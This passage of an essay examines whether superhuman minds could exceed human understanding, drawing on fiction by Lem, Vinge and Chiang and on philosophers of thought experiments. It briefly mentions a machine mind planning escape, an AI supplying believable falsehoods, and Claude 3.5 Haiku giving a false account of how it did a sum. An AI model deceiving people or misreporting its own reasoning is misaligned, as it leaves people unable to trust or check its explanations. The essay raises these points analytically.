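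The rest of his case consists of analogies. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another and cannot measure how much intelligence a concept requires. He also compares people with simple automata, which cannot recognise some patterns that more complex machines can, but concedes that people with unlimited time would be in the same class as the machines. He does cite one formal theorem about comprehension, by Arthur Charlesworth, but it concerns whether an agent can fully comprehend itself and applies to people and machines alike.

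Yampolskiy is more convincing about what people can understand in practice. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, while a machine might hold a trillion. Some explanations may depend on so many items at once that people can never grasp them, which is again the barrier of length. Whether the important explanations are among them depends on the subject, and his arguments cannot settle it in advance.

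### Moving the limit

People have been getting round the limits of memory since they invented writing. Notation also helps them think. Many people can multiply 67 by 43 on paper, but few could do it with LXVII and XLIII. Comparisons help too, and one can build on another. Boudry and colleagues recall that Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Orbits had once been hard to imagine, but later became familiar enough for Ernest Rutherford to use them to explain the atom. Physicists have since replaced his model, but students still begin with it.

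People can understand still more by dividing the work. Boudry and colleagues agree with Heidari and Mohseni that a group can understand what none of its members fully understands, but they admit that each advance tends to take more effort than the last. If there is a limit, they expect it to feel like getting stuck in a swamp, with progress slowing down rather than suddenly stopping. Machines might slow down less than people. People could then fall steadily further behind, as Chiang's human scientists do, without ever meeting anything they could not understand in principle.

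Machines could also teach. A good tutor tries another explanation when the first one fails, and a machine could try thousands on many different students and keep those that worked. AlphaZero's puzzles were a crude version of this, since the grandmasters had only the program's moves to learn from. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could just as easily supply believable falsehoods suited to its listeners, much as parents tell small children that storks bring babies. Students could protect themselves by using what they had learned to predict new cases, since a false explanation will sooner or later lead to a wrong prediction.

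Lem's Golem recommends a more drastic remedy, which is to change the brain itself. This would not refute McGinn, because he defined closure for a particular type of mind, and people who rebuilt their brains might have a different type. But it is hard to say what counts as the same type of mind. If it includes only the unaided brain, people are closed to a working model of the climate, even though they build and use one with mathematics and computers. If it includes every aid that people might invent, then, as Boudry and colleagues insist, anyone who declares a mystery permanent has to show that no combination of those aids would help. McGinn has not shown this for consciousness, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since nobody knows what the aids will be. It is just as hard for Boudry and colleagues to show that some combination would help, and they accept that people may never fully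 comprehend some theories.

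## What can stories show about the real limits?

In "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), one of the first stories the American writer Vernor Vinge published, scientists raise a chimpanzee's intelligence by linking its brain to a computer. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to have the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar and sent it to the magazine editor John W. Campbell. *Vinge's Law* quotes Vinge's account of Campbell's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

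Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, later turned the lesson into a rule that a character cannot be much cleverer than the author, because the author would have to be that clever to know how the character would think. In chess, for example, someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play just as well by making those moves. A weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Novelists can likewise write that a superhuman character succeeds, but they cannot work out how.

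Vinge came to think that the rule applied to the future as well as to fiction. He first tried to say so in print in 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and argued it at greater length in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought these new minds would then design still better ones, and past experience would stop being a guide. In his view, science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they try to work out in detail what technology will do. They had once set such futures millions of years away, but now they kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future" close to their own time.

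Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind that might exist. A "weakly" superhuman mind thinks as people do, only faster. If it ran a million times faster than its owners, it would have more than 2,700 years to plan its escape for each day outside. A "strongly" superhuman mind would be different in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. The comparison is less discouraging than it seems, because people have reached a great many insights in the last thousand years with much the same brain.

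Vinge also wrote that the world would pass beyond human understanding, which is a stronger claim than Campbell's point about invention. No novelist in 1850 could have written a character who explained Einstein's theory of gravity, but students learn it today. So even if nobody can write a greater mind's thoughts in advance, people might still understand every one of those thoughts once they hear them.

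### Writing round the gap

Vinge concluded from Campbell's letter that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage. Otherwise, a writer can show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in one of his stories. Vinge added that an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had used a senile superhuman character. In his later novels, Vinge instead changed the galaxy so that the maximum possible intelligence decreases towards its centre. He told Strange Horizons that realistic stories about interstellar civilisations that have not yet produced superhuman minds need "some almost fantastical assumptions".

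Authors can also make a character somewhat cleverer than themselves by cheating. Yudkowsky says they can plant the means of solving a problem in an earlier chapter, choose only problems that the character can solve, or decide that a plausible plan works. The novelist Larry Niven has pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Asimov's Susan Calvin benefits from most of this, since Asimov devised both the Machines' errors and the pattern that explains them. But these methods produce only a faster or luckier human, close to Vinge's weakly superhuman mind.

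To portray anything stranger, writers have used other techniques. Lem's Honest Annie falls silent. Chiang and Lem tell the story through baffled experts, Chiang through a journal editor and Lem through the reader in the *Solaris* library. The Strugatskys show effects without explaining their causes, such as a battery that powers a car but that no physicist can explain. Golem talks at length, but it talks down to its audience and warns that its images will mislead them.

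All these techniques let the author describe people failing to understand, which any writer can do from experience. The greater mind stays blank.

Stories about superior minds are biased towards failures of explanation, because an author who wanted to show such a mind successfully teaching people its discoveries would have to invent the discoveries. The author could report that the audience understood everything after six months of lectures, but that would leave out the part readers most wanted to hear. A mind that will not or cannot explain itself avoids this problem, so the large number of such minds in fiction may be better evidence of how people write novels than of how superior minds would behave.

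Novelists can now copy a machine's work, an option Campbell didn't foresee. Someone writing about a superhuman chess player could print the moves of the 262-move win, and readers could confirm with a tablebase that White never makes a mistake. The story would then contain better play than any person could devise. But the moves don't explain how they were chosen, so the player's thoughts would remain as unknown as the ocean's, and in this case there may be no thoughts to describe.

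### Experiments in the head

Scientists have sometimes learned from imagined events. Galileo attacked the old view that heavier things fall faster by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. If the old view is right, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. These two conclusions contradict each other, and we can see this without doing an experiment.

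In *Understanding* (1993), the American philosopher Catherine Elgin called thought experiments scientific fictions, and literary fictions aesthetic thought experiments. In her view, experiments and works of art both draw attention to features that are otherwise hard to pick out, as a swatch of cloth shows a customer the colour and pattern of the whole roll. On this view, *Solaris* isolates and exaggerates one feature of research, the difference between recording something and understanding it, so that readers can examine it.

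De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, argue that fiction can do more than the short examples philosophers usually invent. Both rely on the ordinary ability to imagine the future and alternatives to the past, but a novel adds detail and involves readers emotionally. In one of their examples, Jack Vance's *The Languages of Pao* (1958), an adviser remakes a peaceful planet by giving its soldiers, engineers and merchants separate languages. In the soldiers' language, "successful man" means the winner of a fierce contest. De Smedt and De Cruz think the novel's premise, that language completely determines thought, is probably false. Readers can still use the novel to work out what would follow if it were true, including what a ruler might do with it. *Golem XIV* could likewise help readers work out what zones of silence would imply, even if no brain ever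 reaches one.

*Introductory Dispute Concerning Science Fiction, Philosophy, and the Nutritional Content* (De Cruz, De Smedt and Schwitzgebel, 2020) is a fictional argument among the three philosophers in a hotel bar. The character based on Eric Schwitzgebel claims that abstract principles are empty until someone applies them to cases. Thomas Jefferson and his friends could all agree that "all men are created equal" while disagreeing about who should vote. "Some things are beyond human understanding" is the same sort of slogan. Lem, Chiang and Asimov could all have accepted it, but Lem wrote about a limit of the brain, Chiang about a growing backlog, and Asimov about reasons that machines keep to themselves. Comparing their stories makes a reader less likely to confuse these barriers.

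The character Johan, who disagrees with the real Johan De Smedt, answers that details mislead people. He cites a study in which readers considered killing one person to save several. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice someone called Chip Ellsworth III than Tyrone Payton, while conservatives were more willing to sacrifice Payton. Johan adds that an author can cheat by giving the other side bad arguments or writing it out of the story. Eric has already vanished from the bar when Johan says this, and Johan vanishes soon after.

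Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, develop Johan's objection into an argument against Elgin. They argue that a scientist removes everything that might disturb the result, whereas a novelist adds characters, symbols and subplots. They accept that a careful reader may find a thought experiment in a novel, but think she should extract it and test it separately. Part of Golem's lecture survives this test. Even without Golem's wit and authority, the comparison with a traveller who walks east for ever shows that endless progress need not lead everywhere. But the claim that brains pass through zones of silence is supported only by that wit and authority.

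### Evidence from things that never happened

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky objects to people treating films as historical cases, a habit more common than philosophers' use of novels. When he tried to talk about advanced AI, people kept asking whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He complained that although they did not believe the films, they treated the events as if they had happened on some other planet.

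His main reason is that stories contain no probabilities. To show what an honest story would look like, he wrote a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, a black discus with 45%, and one of many other weapons with the remaining 5%. Real authors have to decide what happens even when their characters don't know, and each choice makes the whole story less likely. If a story depends on ten separate assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%.

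Starting from a story also skips most of the work of narrowing down the possible futures. Yudkowsky calls the plot of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition", where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Narrowing 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures down to four takes 98 bits of evidence. Anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* acts as though they already had that evidence.

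Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. Someone had argued that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent, and mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, who is the most advanced character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a man who did not exist. Vinge had chosen to make Tunç weak, for reasons that might have had nothing to do with his forecasts. Campbell's letter suggests one such reason, which is that Vinge knew he could not write a superhuman character at full strength.

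Readers can absorb invented facts without noticing. De Smedt and De Cruz describe an experiment in which people read stories containing false information the researchers had made up, then claimed to have known it already. But De Smedt and De Cruz also cite evidence that reading fiction makes people more comfortable with questions that have no settled answer. That comfort is useful for thinking about the limits of human understanding, as long as readers do not treat *Solaris* as evidence of a real limit.

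### Conceivable, possible and likely

Defenders and critics of fiction often have different claims in mind. Something is conceivable if people can describe it without an obvious contradiction, possible if it could really happen, and likely if there is good reason to expect it. Almost any coherent story shows that its premise is conceivable, which is useful when people have assumed it isn't. *Blindsight*, for example, can make readers less sure that fluent conversation requires a conscious speaker.

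Conceivable things may still be impossible. Until November 2026, a novelist could have written about a mathematician who disproves the Riemann Hypothesis by finding a zero in the wrong place, and experts could have read the book without spotting an error in the premise. The proof shows that no such zero exists, so the plot was always impossible.

The philosopher David Lewis thought that stories could sometimes go further. He found it hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar, and held that if there could, a story could prove it. Plumer (2020), in *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, replies that nobody needs the story, since he believes he has met dignified beggars. Plumer thinks the best general case for learning from fiction is that it can alert people to unrealised possibilities that help them understand the real world, but he warns that stories which seem possible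 are often not. Lewis's example works because readers know enough about begging and dignity to judge whether the two are compatible, but they have no comparable knowledge of minds greater than their own.

A story can prove that an inference fails, however, because readers can check the reasoning themselves. Kelvin's library illustrates that a long record of failure does not by itself prove a permanent limit, which is true whether or not Solaris exists.

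A story needs outside support to show what is likely. Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* argues that invented cases can show that something really happens if real conditions constrain them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker used *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury refuses to believe a black man, to illustrate an injustice that people actually suffer. The novel can do this because it reflects how race worked in the society it describes. Fisher also thinks fiction has an advantage over real cases because a novelist can describe a character's mental life.

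Novelists writing about a superior mind have no known example to constrain them and can't show its thoughts. They have neither problem when they write about the people around it. Lem's account of able scientists leaving a field that has stopped producing results draws on how careers work, and mathematicians now worry that nobody will get a job by explaining a machine's proof. Even novelists' accounts of people call for some caution, because the philosopher Gregory Currie, whose website collects his *Papers on learning from fiction*, finds little evidence that literary talent brings special insight into how minds work.

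### What the stories take for granted

Several of the stories assume that the barrier is permanent, at least for people who keep the brains they were born with. This is conceivable, and McGinn and his critics still disagree about whether it is true of any real subject. The stories are not evidence of how likely it is, and a lasting barrier makes a better novel than one that falls within a week. The record with real systems is mixed so far: the machine proof of the Robbins conjecture was shortened to a readable length within days, but nobody has explained the 262-move chess win in 24 years.

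Fictional minds also tend to have little interest in explaining themselves. Annie and the ocean ignore people, and the metahumans no longer write for them. A machine like that is surely possible, since people often keep their reasons to themselves, but whether anyone builds one depends on what its makers want. Today's chatbots will explain almost anything at any length, but the explanation may be false, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in a sum it had done another way. Readers who start from Lem may therefore worry about how to get a machine to explain itself, when they more urgently need ways to check its explanations.

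The least noticeable assumption in these stories is that the same gap separates humans from superior minds in every subject. Golem places minds on one ladder, Vinge compares people with dogs, and Chiang's metahumans have taken over original research in all the sciences. Yudkowsky warns that once a bundle of separate assumptions has a short name, people treat it as one thing. "Superior mind" is such a name. It combines speed, memory, new concepts and better judgment, but a mind can have some of these without the others, as real systems do. AlphaZero plays chess better than anyone and can do nothing outside board games. In the work on the Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge chose the direction while Claude proposed the long chain of theta lifts. Of these novelists, Watts came closest to such a division of labour, with a crew of altered specialists who are each far ahead of ordinary people in one field.
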